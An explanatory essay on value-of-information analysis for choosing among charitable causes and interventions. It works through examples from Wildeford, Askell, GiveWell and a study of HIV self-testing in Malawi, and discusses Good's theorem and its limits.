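# The value of information and exploration in choosing among causes and interventions

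## How to put a value on information before a choice

Value of information is a measure from decision theory of how much better a choice will turn out, on average, if the chooser learns something first. Statisticians worked out the mathematics in the mid-twentieth century, and health economists began using it around 1999 to decide which medical studies to fund (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020, *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*). Philanthropists can use it too, because they face the same choice between acting on the best option they know of and spending some of their money and time finding out whether another is better.

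Philanthropists choose among both causes and interventions. A cause is a broad problem, such as malaria or the risks from AI, and an intervention is a particular way of working on it, such as handing out bed nets. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. According to the essay *Doing Prioritization Better*, most of its main organisations sorted their work as of 2025 into three broad groups of causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. Nobody knows precisely how these compare. Exploitation means putting money into whatever now looks best, and exploration means paying to learn how good the options are. A funder who chooses repeatedly needs the more elaborate models known as bandit problems, but a single choice is enough to set out the definitions.

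### The two formulas

The calculation starts from a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, and a payoff for each option in each state. The chooser also needs a prior, the probabilities she assigns to those states before seeing new evidence. She then uses the evidence to update the prior to a posterior, the probabilities she assigns afterwards. The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by her current probabilities.

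Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give the standard formulas. Write d for an option, θ for the true state of the world, U(d, θ) for the payoff and E for an expected value. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is then

EVPI = E_θ[ max_d U(d, θ) ] − max_d E_θ[ U(d, θ) ]

In the first term, the chooser learns the true state and then picks the best option for it, and the formula averages the results over the states she might learn. In the second term, she picks one option before learning the state and keeps it whatever the state turns out to be.

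Real studies are imprecise and sometimes wrong. If X stands for the data a particular study might produce, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

EVSI = E_X[ max_d E_θ|X[ U(d, θ) ] ] − max_d E_θ[ U(d, θ) ]

The chooser now picks the best option given her posterior after seeing X, and the formula averages over the results she might see. Subtracting the cost of the study from its EVSI gives its net benefit. EVPI is much easier to compute than EVSI and can rule out some studies. A study that costs more than the EVPI cannot be worth buying, though one that costs less may not be either.

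### A foundation with two options

Wildeford (2016), in *How should we prioritize cause prioritization?*, imagines a foundation with $30 million to give to one of two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation would spend it on bed nets, which would certainly save 10,000 lives. Mercy for Animals would spend it on online adverts promoting vegetarianism. The adverts would either do as much good as saving 1,000,000 lives or have no effect.

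| | Adverts work (10%) | Adverts do nothing (90%) | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to adverts | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| All to nets | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Wildeford says he made up the 10%, and he puts animal and human lives on one scale only to simplify the arithmetic. On these figures, the adverts do more good in expectation as long as their chance of working is above 1%, so a foundation that had to choose today would give them all its money.

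Suppose the foundation could learn for certain whether the adverts work. If they don't, which is 90% likely, it will switch to nets and save 10,000 lives instead of none. If they do, it will stay with the adverts and nothing changes. The expected value with perfect information is 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 109,000 lives, and the EVPI is 9,000. The information adds only 9% to the expected result, even though the foundation's default choice is 90% likely to be wrong. This is because choosing the adverts forgoes only the 10,000 lives nets would have saved if the adverts fail, but saves 990,000 more lives than nets if they work.

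Wildeford first converts the 9,000 lives to dollars at $3,000 each, the cost of saving a life with nets, and gets $27 million. A reader replying to the post pointed out that this is about ten times too high. The foundation was going to spend its money on the adverts, which save far more lives per dollar, so the reader's corrected figure is about $2.4 million. Calculating the break-even fee directly confirms the correction. If the foundation pays a fee of $c million and the payoffs shrink in proportion to the money left, it breaks even when (30 − c)/30 × 109,000 = 100,000, which gives c ≈ 2.48. If it paid $27 million, it would have $3 million left and could expect to save 10,900 lives.

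All of this assumes, as Rothery and colleagues do, that the chooser is risk-neutral and cares only about the expected number of lives saved. Many trustees would balk at a 90% chance of achieving nothing. If they would otherwise have chosen the nets, learning the truth raises the expected result from 10,000 lives to 109,000, a gain eleven times as large as the risk-neutral chooser's. The value of information therefore depends on what a particular funder would have done without it.

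### When the study can be wrong

Now suppose the seller is a researcher who is right 95% of the time, whether or not the adverts work. If the foundation acts on the researcher's result, it can expect to save 103,600 lives, so the study is worth 3,600 lives.

The arithmetic is easier to follow using the posterior probability. A negative result comes up 86% of the time and lowers the chance that the adverts work from 10% to 0.58%, below the 1% tipping point. The adverts are then worth an expected 5,814 lives, against 10,000 for the nets, so switching to the nets gains 4,186. Multiplying that by the 86% chance of a negative result gives an expected gain of 3,600 lives. Wildeford offers a rule of thumb of the same form, that the value of a piece of prioritization research is roughly the chance that it changes the decision times the improvement when it does.

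Wildeford works the example only for particular accuracies, but it has a general formula, and the formula contains a surprise. If the study is right with probability a, following it yields

0.1 × [a × 1,000,000 + (1 − a) × 10,000] + 0.9 × a × 10,000 = 108,000a + 1,000 lives.

Setting this equal to the 100,000 lives that the foundation expects to save without a study gives a = 0.917, so a study that is less than about 91.7% accurate is worth nothing. For example, if a study that is 90% accurate gives a negative result, the adverts still have a 1.2% chance of working, which is enough to make them the better bet. The foundation would choose the adverts whichever way the result came out, so it should not pay anything for the study.

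The bar is so high because a false negative loses 990,000 lives, while a correct negative saves only 10,000. If the study correctly identifies a share s of real successes and a share t of real failures, following it is worth 9,000t − 99,000(1 − s) lives to the foundation. A study that never misses a success but identifies only half of the failures is therefore worth 4,500 lives, more than the 95% accurate study, even though it gives the right answer only 55% of the time. Someone designing a study for this foundation should put avoiding false negatives ahead of nearly everything else.

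Buying several studies helps. Wildeford calculates the value of one, three and five independent studies, each 95% accurate, assuming the foundation follows the majority result. The same method gives the value of two studies, if the foundation drops the adverts only when both are negative, and the highest total fee worth paying for each number of studies.

| Studies | Expected lives | Gain over no study | Highest fee worth paying |
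|---|---|---|---|
| One | 103,600 | 3,600 | $1.04 million |
| Two | 107,875 | 7,875 | $2.19 million |
| Three | 108,217 | 8,217 | $2.28 million |
| Five | 108,875 | 8,875 | $2.45 million |
| Perfect information | 109,000 | 9,000 | $2.48 million |

The second study adds 4,275 lives, more than the first did. When the adverts work, two false negatives in a row happen only once in 400 times, so the more harmful mistake, rejecting adverts that work, almost disappears. The third study adds just 342 lives. Wildeford's conclusion that each extra researcher is worth less than the one before is therefore right in the long run but wrong at the start. A foundation with a budget for two studies should buy them one at a time and commission the second only if the first is negative, because a single further study could not change the decision after a positive result. It gets the same 7,875 lives and saves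 the second fee 14% of the time. The gain depends on the studies being independent, since a second team that repeats the first team's mistakes adds nothing.

### The random guesser and Good's theorem

What about a seller who tosses a coin? Putting a = 0.5 into the formula gives 55,000 lives, and Wildeford concludes that such a huckster's information has negative value, worse than no information at all. This is a mistake, though a natural one. The 55,000 is the value of obeying the huckster. A foundation that knows he is guessing has no reason to obey him. After his verdict the chance that the adverts work is 10%, exactly what it was before, so the foundation funds the adverts and expects its 100,000 lives. His information is worth zero, and the only way to lose by it is to pay for it or to believe it. (A seller who was reliably wrong would be useful, since one could do the opposite of what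 he advised.)

In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, in general, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected value. Torsell (2024) sets out the history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good's theorem was an answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

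The proof turns on one inequality. For every option j and every possible result k, let f(j, k) be the probability of getting that result multiplied by the expected payoff of the option once the result is in. An agent who chooses without looking gets the best single option summed over all results. An agent who looks can take the best option for each result separately. And

Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

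because sticking to one option throughout is among the things the second agent is free to do. With the 95% accurate study, the adverts contribute 95,000 lives in the positive case and 5,000 in the negative case, and the nets contribute 1,400 and 8,600. Taking the larger figure in each case gives 95,000 + 8,600 = 103,600. Choosing one option for both cases gives at most 100,000. The two sides are equal only when a single option is best whatever the result, which is exactly the situation of the foundation with a study below 91.7% accuracy, and of the foundation listening to the huckster.

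The theorem rests on assumptions that Ahmed and Salow list in *Don't Look Now*. The agent maximizes expected utility. She updates by conditionalization, so when she learns a fact, she adopts the probabilities she previously held conditional on it. Looking takes no money or time and closes off no opportunities. It also doesn't affect anything the payoffs depend on. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a racing tipster who may be no good. His tip still cannot hurt on average, because the bettor weighs it by how reliable she thinks he is. The guarantee is only about averages, so looking can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. About once in 200 times, the 95% accurate study will lead the foundation to reject adverts that work, and 990,000 fewer lives will be saved.

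Philosophers have built cases in which the theorem fails. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can find out for free who the villain is. She should decline, because knowing would spoil the novel and so change the payoff. Ahmed and Salow's main case involves a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A person glancing at it can tell the hand's position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the person would conclude that the number is probably even, when it is odd. The same error happens at every position. If the person could then pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or on even that returns $1 if it wins, they would always buy the losing bet. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example depends on a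 disputed view of what a person learns from an inexact glance.

Unmarked clocks matter little to a foundation choosing between adverts and nets, but another exception is more relevant. *Can free evidence be bad?*, a paper by Bradley and Steele, shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, who will not commit to a single probability, at least under the plausible decision rules for such agents. Many funders would refuse to put the chance that online adverts work at 10% rather than 2% or 30%. For them, free evidence is not guaranteed to be harmless, though it is hard to see how it would do harm in a case this simple.

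### What raises and lowers the value

A study is worth more, often much more, when the options are close in expected value. If the adverts' prior chance of working were 1%, so that adverts and nets came out level, the 95% accurate study would be worth 8,910 lives instead of 3,600. If the prior were above about 16%, the study would be worth nothing, because even a negative result would leave the adverts ahead. This is a real weakness of such calculations, because Wildeford made up the 10%, and a modest change to it can remove the case for the research. The value of a study also depends on how firmly the chooser holds the prior. A probability is resilient if new evidence is unlikely to move it much, and the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Value of information* notes that information is usually worth more when the relevant probabilities are less resilient. For example, one decent trial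 will move a 10% estimate further if the estimate rests on a hunch than if it rests on twenty earlier trials.

The value of information rises with the stakes and with the number of people who use the answer. If every payoff in the example were ten times as large, every value of information would be too. Fenwick and colleagues work through a choice among three treatments in which perfect information is worth 2 units of health per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years, and a discount for later years, that comes to 943 units, or about $47 million at $50,000 a unit. A foundation that publishes its study can also count the better choices of other funders. The weak point in such totals is the estimate of how long the decision will stay relevant. Fenwick and colleagues report that published analyses tend to use one year and then ten to twenty, without clear justification, though the choice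 can change the results greatly. Wildeford gives an example of lost relevance, in which Facebook bans animal-rights adverts after a study has shown that they work.

Nobody gains from a study that the decision-maker will ignore. If the foundation's trustees will choose the adverts whatever the study finds, its value falls from 3,600 lives to zero. If there is an even chance that they will act on a negative result, the study is worth 1,800 lives.

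If a funder can undo its choice, it can act on its best guess while a study runs and still use the results. Wildeford points out that funders also learn by acting, particularly with a new kind of project whose problems nobody can foresee through desk research. If the choice is hard to undo, late evidence is of little use, so the case for learning first is stronger. Fenwick and colleagues describe how a health system can respond when a treatment looks cost-effective but needs, for example, expensive new buildings. It can pay for the treatment only for patients enrolled in the research, which avoids spending money it can't recover before the results are in. The drawback is that everyone else goes without what may be the best treatment in the meantime.

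Cost and delay both reduce the good the foundation can do once the answer arrives. The foundation should pay no more than 3.5% of its budget for the 95% accurate study, which is the $1.04 million in the table. Even if the study were free, the foundation should decline it if waiting for the result would reduce the good its money can do by more than 3.5%. For perfect information, the limit is 8.3%. The loss from waiting a year could easily exceed either limit if the problem is getting worse or the chance to help is disappearing. This concern is greatest for funders who expect advanced AI soon.

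## A new drug against two proven ones

The philosopher Amanda Askell argued in *The Moral Value of Information* (2017) that when two charities are expected to do equal amounts of good, donors should generally support the one with far less evidence behind it. Their support can show whether that charity works, and they can use that knowledge in later choices. Most donors would pick the better-tested charity instead. Askell made the case again in a book chapter, *Evidence Neutrality and the Moral Value of Information* (2019).

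### Two coins

Askell explains the idea with two coins. Nobody has tested the first, which could be fair or biased to any degree. The second has landed heads about half the time over a million flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is 50% for both coins, but that estimate is more resilient for the second.

If every degree of bias was equally likely to begin with, five heads in a row raise the chance of heads on the untested coin's next flip from 50% to 6/7, or about 86%. The same five heads raise it from 50% to 50.00025% for the other coin, which landed heads 500,000 times in its first million flips.

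A probability can also be resilient without any testing. If Askell had taken the untested coin from a stack of fair ones, the 50% would be fairly firm before anyone flipped it. Similarly, a new project may have no track record of its own but belong to a type that has failed fifty times. The low estimate of its chance of success is then resilient, so a trial probably won't change it.

Askell thinks that low resilience also explains why people refuse to say how likely a project is to work. They may have a precise probability in mind but keep it to themselves because they expect the next bit of evidence to overturn it. If she is right, a funder who won't choose between 2%, 10% and 30% for the online adverts may still have precise beliefs, and Good's theorem would still apply to the funder.

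In a game that pays $1 for each correct call, the tested and untested coins are equally good for a single flip. On the second flip the untested coin is better, because a player who calls whatever came up first will be right two times in three. In a long game she learns the coin's bias and is right three times in four on average, compared with half the time for the tested coin. So if she has to pick one coin for the whole game, she should pick the one she knows less about.

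### The trial

Askell's main example has two diseases that doctors cannot tell apart. Drug A costs $100 and adds ten years of life if the patient has Disease A, but does nothing for Disease B. Drug B does the reverse. If the diseases are equally common, each drug adds an expected five years, and many trials support those figures. Drug C also costs $100 and works to some extent on both diseases, but it has had only one trial, in which patients lived many years longer. A doctor who thinks most new drugs do nothing or do harm will expect a smaller benefit than the trial showed, and Askell supposes that the doctor's estimate is six years.

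One way to do better is to learn about the patient. A $60 diagnostic test would get everyone the right drug, so $160 would buy ten years, or 6.25 years per $100. This is slightly better than Drug C, but the advantage would disappear if the test cost about $67. Askell then turns from the test to the value of learning about the drug.

The doctor, who is already prescribing Drug C, assumes that it adds either two years or ten, with equal probability, and that a $5,000 trial would show which. If it adds ten, she keeps prescribing it and the trial has gained her nothing. If it adds two, she goes back to Drug A or B, and each later patient gains five expected years instead of two. The trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years per later patient. This is an EVPI because the trial removes all doubt about which figure is right, and all of it comes from the chance that Drug C adds only two years.

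The same $5,000 would pay for 50 courses of Drug C, which add 300 years of life. The trial adds an average of 1.5 years for each later patient, so it takes 200 later patients to make up those 300 years. The transcript of Askell's talk says 2,000, which is ten times too high on her own figures and would fit a trial costing $50,000. The mistake weakens her case, since the trial is a much better buy than she claimed. A fixed budget also gives a break-even point of 200 patients. With $25,000 and no trial, a hospital can treat 250 patients and add 1,500 years. If it pays for the trial first, it can treat 200 patients at an average of 7.5 years each, which also adds 1,500 years.

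She notes that no modern medical system would let the doctor prescribe Drug C on so little evidence. A doctor who sticks to the proven drugs would gain even more from the trial. The expected gain is 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5 years per later patient, which makes up for the trial's losses after 100 such patients.

Drug C starts a year ahead in this example. The table shows results for different chances that C is the ten-year drug, assuming that without a trial the doctor prescribes whichever drug has the higher expected value.

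| Chance that C adds ten years | Expected years from C | Choice without a trial | Years gained per later patient | Later patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | C | 1.5 | 200 |
| 37.5% | 5 | Any of the three | 1.875 | 134 |
| 10% | 2.8 | A or B | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1% | 2.08 | A or B | 0.05 | 5,000 |

As with the adverts and the nets, the trial is worth most when the options are tied, which is the situation Askell's thesis describes. Weak evidence is also most useful then, because a small shift is enough to decide the choice, so any study that is right more often than a coin toss has some value. At 50%, by contrast, a study must be right more than 62.5% of the time before a bad result would lead the doctor to drop Drug C.

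The general principle behind this is Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected value. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that the theorem can fail under decision theories that let people give extra weight to risk, so a very cautious funder might not accept the argument.

### Distrust of thin evidence

Askell was answering *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), in which the charity evaluator GiveWell objected to donors who rank options by rough estimates and ignore how rough they are. In its example, a person could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Ranking by raw estimates favours the research. It also gives charities an incentive to advertise an impressive programme and disclose little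 about how they run it.

GiveWell's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. It compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66. Under the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

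For charities, GiveWell uses a model in which both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve. The corrected figure is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the less precise one counts for less. If Drug C's one trial had shown twelve extra years, and the doctor had an equally precise prior centred on zero, she would arrive at Askell's six. The model heavily discounts extravagant claims. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error in an estimate of X has standard deviation X, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01.

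The philosopher Toby Ord, replying under the post, agreed that estimates need this kind of correction, but said that GiveWell had confused the goal of maximizing expected value with how to calculate it. He also thought the bell curve was the wrong prior for the most extreme cases. A prior that leaves more room for extraordinary successes would shrink extraordinary claims by less.

Askell can accept nearly all of GiveWell's argument. A sceptical prior lowers the expected value of a poorly tested option, and the doctor's estimate of six years in her example already includes that correction. She claims that if the options have equal expected value after the correction, the one with less evidence is the better one to test. She concedes that, given a sceptical prior, an intervention may need substantial evidence before its expected value rises much above that of doing nothing. Ties between a proven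 intervention and a barely tested one may therefore be rare.

But a trial can be worthwhile even when the new drug looks worse than the proven ones. At 10% in the table, the doctor thinks Drug C is little more than half as good as the proven drugs, and she is right not to prescribe it. She should still pay for the trial if she expects more than 500 later patients. Her scepticism doesn't start to count heavily against the trial as well until the figure falls to about 1%.

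GiveWell also objected that explicit expected-value reasoning doesn't reward investigation. This is wrong in general, because the reasoning can count the value of information. But the objection holds for people who skip the sceptical adjustment. A doctor who took the first trial literally and felt sure that Drug C added twelve years would see no reason to run another. Unless the adjustment comes first, the calculation will undervalue the studies that could expose the error.

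GiveWell now makes most of these adjustments inside its estimates. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) gives the example of treating children for intestinal worms. One trial found a large effect on their income as adults, but GiveWell counts only 13% of it because nobody has replicated the result and the effect looks implausibly large. GiveWell applies little or no discount to the results of the seasonal malaria medicine trials.

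Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible values. This would guard against the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of the option that looks best. GiveWell declined, arguing that its best guesses already include its scepticism, so a further penalty would move its decisions away from what it believes. It admits it doesn't know whether its adjustments are the right size, since it rarely observes the true effects.

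Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, leaves more room for caution. Its *Hits-Based Giving* treats two $1 million grants as equally promising if one will certainly prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. But the funder also holds that uncertainty "can be a practical reason to favor lower-risk opportunities", even when a riskier one looks better in theory. It suspects that its models and intuitions tend to be too optimistic, and failed bets can have real downsides.

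Both are reasons to lower the estimate for a risky grant, so they don't conflict with Askell's argument. Preferring safer grants is a reasonable substitute when nobody can say how large the correction should be. But a funder who marks a grant down for optimism and then also prefers the safer one risks correcting twice for the same problem. Coefficient Giving has no general preference for safer grants, and it expects a few successes to account for much of the good it does.

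Its two grants also show how risk differs from thin evidence. If the risky grant's 10% chance of success is a fresh draw each time, like a lottery, one grant's result can't help predict the next. But if there is a 10% chance that the whole approach works, and one grant would reveal whether it does, later money could go to whichever option is better. Each later $1 million would then prevent an expected 950 deaths (0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 500), compared with 500 from the certain grant. Askell's argument favours the risky grant only in the second case.

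### What the money has to teach

Askell thinks exploring is most cost-effective when an option has high expected value but low resilience (new evidence could easily change the estimate), when people can use the answer repeatedly, and when getting the information takes little money or time. Someone with cars driving towards her should get out of the way before doing any research, and someone who sees a drowning child should likewise rescue the child first, whatever the research might teach.

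The trial is useful only if there are later choices to make, and the figure of 200 patients assumes there will be. If a better treatment replaces all three drugs after the first 50 patients, the trial will have been a waste. Someone must also be free to act on the result, though it needn't be the person who paid for the trial. Askell expects effective altruism to last for generations and so to use what it learns for a long time. It can do so only while the interventions it has studied remain available and work in much the same way.

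Testing an intervention also differs from investing in it. Askell's conclusion is about investing, but the $5,000 in her example pays for a trial. If the hospital spent the money on 50 more courses of Drug C without recording how long the patients lived, it would learn nothing.

The same gap appears when she describes donors who each give $100 to a charity that works to reduce existential risk. Amy gives for the direct good it does, Bella gives mainly to find out how much good that is, and Carla wants to give humanity more time to work out which causes are best. Bella's plan makes sense only if the charity's results will differ depending on how good it is, and her $100 reveals exactly as much as Amy's does.

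Askell went further in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (2018). She said that a funder might be right to choose an experimental malaria programme over bed nets even while expecting it to do less direct good. The sceptical doctor at 10% shows how this could work. Suppose she could learn the truth by giving Drug C to 50 patients. Together they would lose an expected 110 years of life compared with taking the proven drugs, and using what she learned would make up that loss after 220 later patients.

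Robert Wiblin, her interviewer, replied that this holds as long as the funder measures the impact well. They had been discussing cluelessness, the problem that nobody can foresee an action's long-run effects, which may be much larger than its immediate ones. Wiblin suggested that a funder could study those effects at length and remain just as clueless. Askell agreed that her argument doesn't solve that problem.

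A grant with no measurable result gains nothing from the argument because, as with the coin-tossing seller's verdict, the funder's posterior will equal her prior whatever she sees. This is true even if her estimate has low resilience, meaning that evidence would move it a long way, because no evidence will arrive. She has to judge the grant on its direct expected value alone, after the same sceptical correction as any other.

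## HIV self-testing in Malawi and the decision to pay for a study first

Governments face the same kind of choice as the doctor with Drug C, but on a much larger scale. An HIV self-test lets people take their own sample and read the result in private, though anyone who tests positive still has to go to a clinic for diagnosis and treatment. In *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (2020), Woods, Schmitt and colleagues asked whether Malawi should start a self-testing programme straight away or pay for a study first. Most of the team worked at the University of York's Centre for Health Economics.

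They measured benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Their forecasts came from HIV Synthesis, a model that simulates individuals as they catch HIV, fall ill and get treatment. An earlier project had fitted the model to data from Malawi and run it for many versions of a testing programme, varying how many people the programme tested, how well it reached those with HIV and what each test cost. Each run covered 50 years.

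The team's best guess was that self-testing would avert 1,884,832 DALYs and add $888 million to costs. The team assumed that other HIV services would avert one DALY for every $500, so spending this money on self-testing would displace services that would avert 1,776,407 DALYs, leaving a net gain of 108,425. On current evidence Malawi should go ahead, but the margin is narrow, since self-testing costs $471 per DALY averted, compared with $500 for the other services.

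### How the calculation works

Analysts usually value information by simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw a value for each one, and work out which policy would be best if those values were true. After thousands of draws, they average the outcomes of the best policy in each draw and subtract the average outcome of the single policy that does best overall. The difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). To value an actual study, they simulate the results it might report instead of using the true values, then subtract the study's cost and what patients lose while waiting for its results.

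Woods and colleagues use a small example to show where the value of information comes from. A treatment programme costs $450,000 in a health system that can avert a DALY for $300, so it must avert 1,500 DALYs to break even. Its benefit depends on the share of patients who respond, which is probably about 10% but could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 19%. If 5% respond, the programme averts about 1,210 DALYs and should not be funded, but if 12% respond, it averts about 2,130 and should be.

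The programme averts 1,868 DALYs on average, a net gain of 368, so a funder would pay for it without a study. A study helps only in the draws where fewer than about 7% of patients respond, because it keeps the funder from paying for a programme with a net loss. Averaged over all the draws, the study saves 59 DALYs. At $300 per DALY, the funder should pay at most about $17,800 for it.

For Malawi the team had to take a shortcut, because nobody had run the HIV model with random draws of its inputs. They fitted curves to the results of existing runs to show how costs and DALYs changed with one uncertain input at a time. They then weighted the result at each value of that input by the value's probability, based on a review of the few self-testing studies available in 2015. They published the calculation as a spreadsheet for others to use.

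### Resolving one unknown

Whether self-testing is worthwhile depends mainly on the cost of finding each new case. This is the cost per person offered a test, divided by the share of those people whom a clinic later diagnoses with HIV. The team therefore considered two studies, one of the programme's costs and one of the share diagnosed.

Learning one input while the rest stay uncertain has its own formula. Write φ for the input the study measures and ψ for all the others. The expected value of partial perfect information is

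EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[ max_d E_ψ|φ[ U(d, φ, ψ) ] ] − max_d E_φ,ψ[ U(d, φ, ψ) ]

The chooser learns φ, averages over everything she still doesn't know, and picks the best option. Her expected gain from learning φ can't exceed the EVPI, and no study of φ alone can be worth more than that gain.

The value of resolving two unknowns together can be higher or lower than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a programme has an expected net benefit of 3,000 DALYs, and each of two unknowns is equally likely to add 2,000 or subtract 2,000. Learning either one alone is worthless, because even bad news leaves an expected benefit of 1,000. Learning both is worth 250 DALYs, because there is a one in four chance that both are bad, and the funder could then avoid a loss of 1,000. If the expected benefit were instead 1,000, learning each alone would be worth 500 and learning both would be worth 750. A funder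 who values studies one by one can therefore reject a pair worth funding, or fund two studies that protect against much the same loss.

The results for Malawi were as follows.

| | Outcomes study | Cost study |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing stops being worthwhile if | Clinics diagnose under 5% of the target group | It costs over $9.98 per eligible person |
| Chance of this | 33% | 33% |
| DALYs averted if the answer came at once | 41,740 | 89,375 |
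| Time the study takes | 3 years | 1 year |
| DALYs averted if the programme starts now | 12,376 | 66,380 |
| DALYs averted if the programme waits | −19,869 | 66,996 |

### Why the study of costs won

Both studies had a 33% chance of changing the decision. The cost study was worth more because changing the decision after bad news about costs would avert about 270,000 DALYs on average, compared with about 126,000 after bad news about diagnoses. These averages are each study's instant value divided by 33%. One likely reason for the gap is that the share diagnosed can't fall below zero, while costs have no upper limit.

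The cost study is faster, which widens the gap between the two studies. Waiting a year for it loses about 22,400 DALYs, which still leaves a gain of 67,000. Waiting three years for the outcomes study loses about 61,600, more than its information is worth, so Malawi would do better to launch the programme with no study than to wait for that one. Good's theorem still holds, because it covers only free information, and getting this information means going three years without a useful programme.

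The government could also start the programme and run the study alongside it, stopping the programme if the results are unfavourable. The outcomes study then becomes worthwhile, with a value of about 12,400 DALYs. For the cost study, the table shows almost no difference between starting now and waiting, but it probably understates the value of starting now. The team assumed that tests already done would bring no further benefit once the programme stopped, and they acknowledge that this makes starting now look worse than it is. The error may be large. Waiting a year loses 11% of the benefit Malawi could expect if it had the cost study's results. If a bad programme caused losses at the same rate, running it for a year would lose about 10,000 DALYs, but the table implies a loss of 23,000.

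The main argument for waiting is that the government can't recover set-up costs if it stops the programme. Woods and colleagues suggest that Malawi should wait for the cost study if these costs are large, and start the programme and run both studies if they are small.

Woods and colleagues don't deduct the price of either study. They estimate the most a funder should pay, which is $33.5 million for the cost study if the programme waits. If that study cost $2 million, the money could have averted 4,000 DALYs elsewhere at $500 each, leaving a net gain of 63,000. All of these estimates of a study's value are upper limits, because they assume that the study measures its target perfectly and that the government acts on the result.

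### The $500 assumption

The team chose $500 per DALY averted because foreign aid pays for most of Malawi's HIV services, and other HIV programmes that the country has struggled to expand cost about that much. One estimate for health spending in general in Malawi is $138 per DALY averted. At that rate, $888 million spent elsewhere would avert 6.4 million DALYs, more than three times as many as self-testing would. Woods and colleagues found that even optimistic study results could not justify the programme at the lower figure, so neither study would be worth anything.

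As in the earlier examples, research loses its value once one option is clearly better than the others. But the most valuable thing to know about self-testing may then be what its money would otherwise fund. If the programme displaced general health care, launching it would add a net 4.6 million DALYs to Malawi's disease burden, many times the benefit of either study. Woods and colleagues note that such displacement could become a practical concern as HIV services come to depend more on Malawi's own budget.

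*Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions* (2022), a paper on how Malawi evaluates health technologies, reports that self-testing was already in use there, funded mostly by donors, and was spreading slowly. The government had never formally assessed it and was not waiting for a study's results. A study could still have helped the donors, but the estimate of 67,000 DALYs assumes that someone would expand or stop the whole programme depending on the result.

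The case study applies a wider framework that Woods, Rothery and colleagues (2018), in *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health*, designed for international research funders. The funder first identifies the decisions a study could change and the people those decisions affect. It then estimates the study's value in each country and adds up the results, since a finding from Malawi may also apply in neighbouring countries. A study can also be worth its cost if it shows where a programme works best, because a government can then run the programme only there. Finally, the funder compares types of study and accounts for anything lost through delay. Schmitt, Ochalek and colleagues (2021), in *Concomitant health benefits package design and research prioritisation*, extended the approach to all the services Malawi's health system aims to provide, so that planners could see which gap in the evidence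 mattered most.

### GiveWell's eyeglasses trial

GiveWell estimates the value of research before funding it. It spends about $10 million a year on new randomized trials, money that could otherwise go directly to programmes (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025, *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*). In 2025 it made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to get better information (GiveWell, *Podcast Episode 26*).

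GiveWell compares programmes with giving the same money as cash to very poor households. A programme rated 10x does ten times as much good per dollar as cash, and in mid-2023 that was roughly the lowest rating GiveWell would accept. It rates research on the same scale, by estimating how much money a study will redirect and how much more good that money will do.

GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision* describes a $4.8 million trial from May 2024, to which another funder contributed $1 million. The researchers are giving glasses to working-age adults in India and Kenya who can't see well close up, to test whether their households can then afford to consume more. GiveWell's best guess was that glasses were worth 13x, but it doubted that the income gains seen in jobs such as sewing would extend to everyone else.

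In GiveWell's calculation, the trial has a 5% chance of failing. If it succeeds, there is a 70% chance that glasses turn out to exceed the 10x bar. GiveWell also estimates a 70% chance that it would fund glasses without any trial, at $34.4 million a year, or an average of $24.1 million. A good result would therefore increase expected funding by $10.3 million a year, and a bad one would reduce it by $24.1 million.

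| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it changes funding | 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 20% | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 20% |
| Money moved each year | $10.3 million | $24.1 million |
| Rating of glasses, against 10x elsewhere | 11x | 9x |
| Gain per dollar moved | 1x | 1x |
| Value over ten years, as cash transfers | $16.7 million | $39.0 million |

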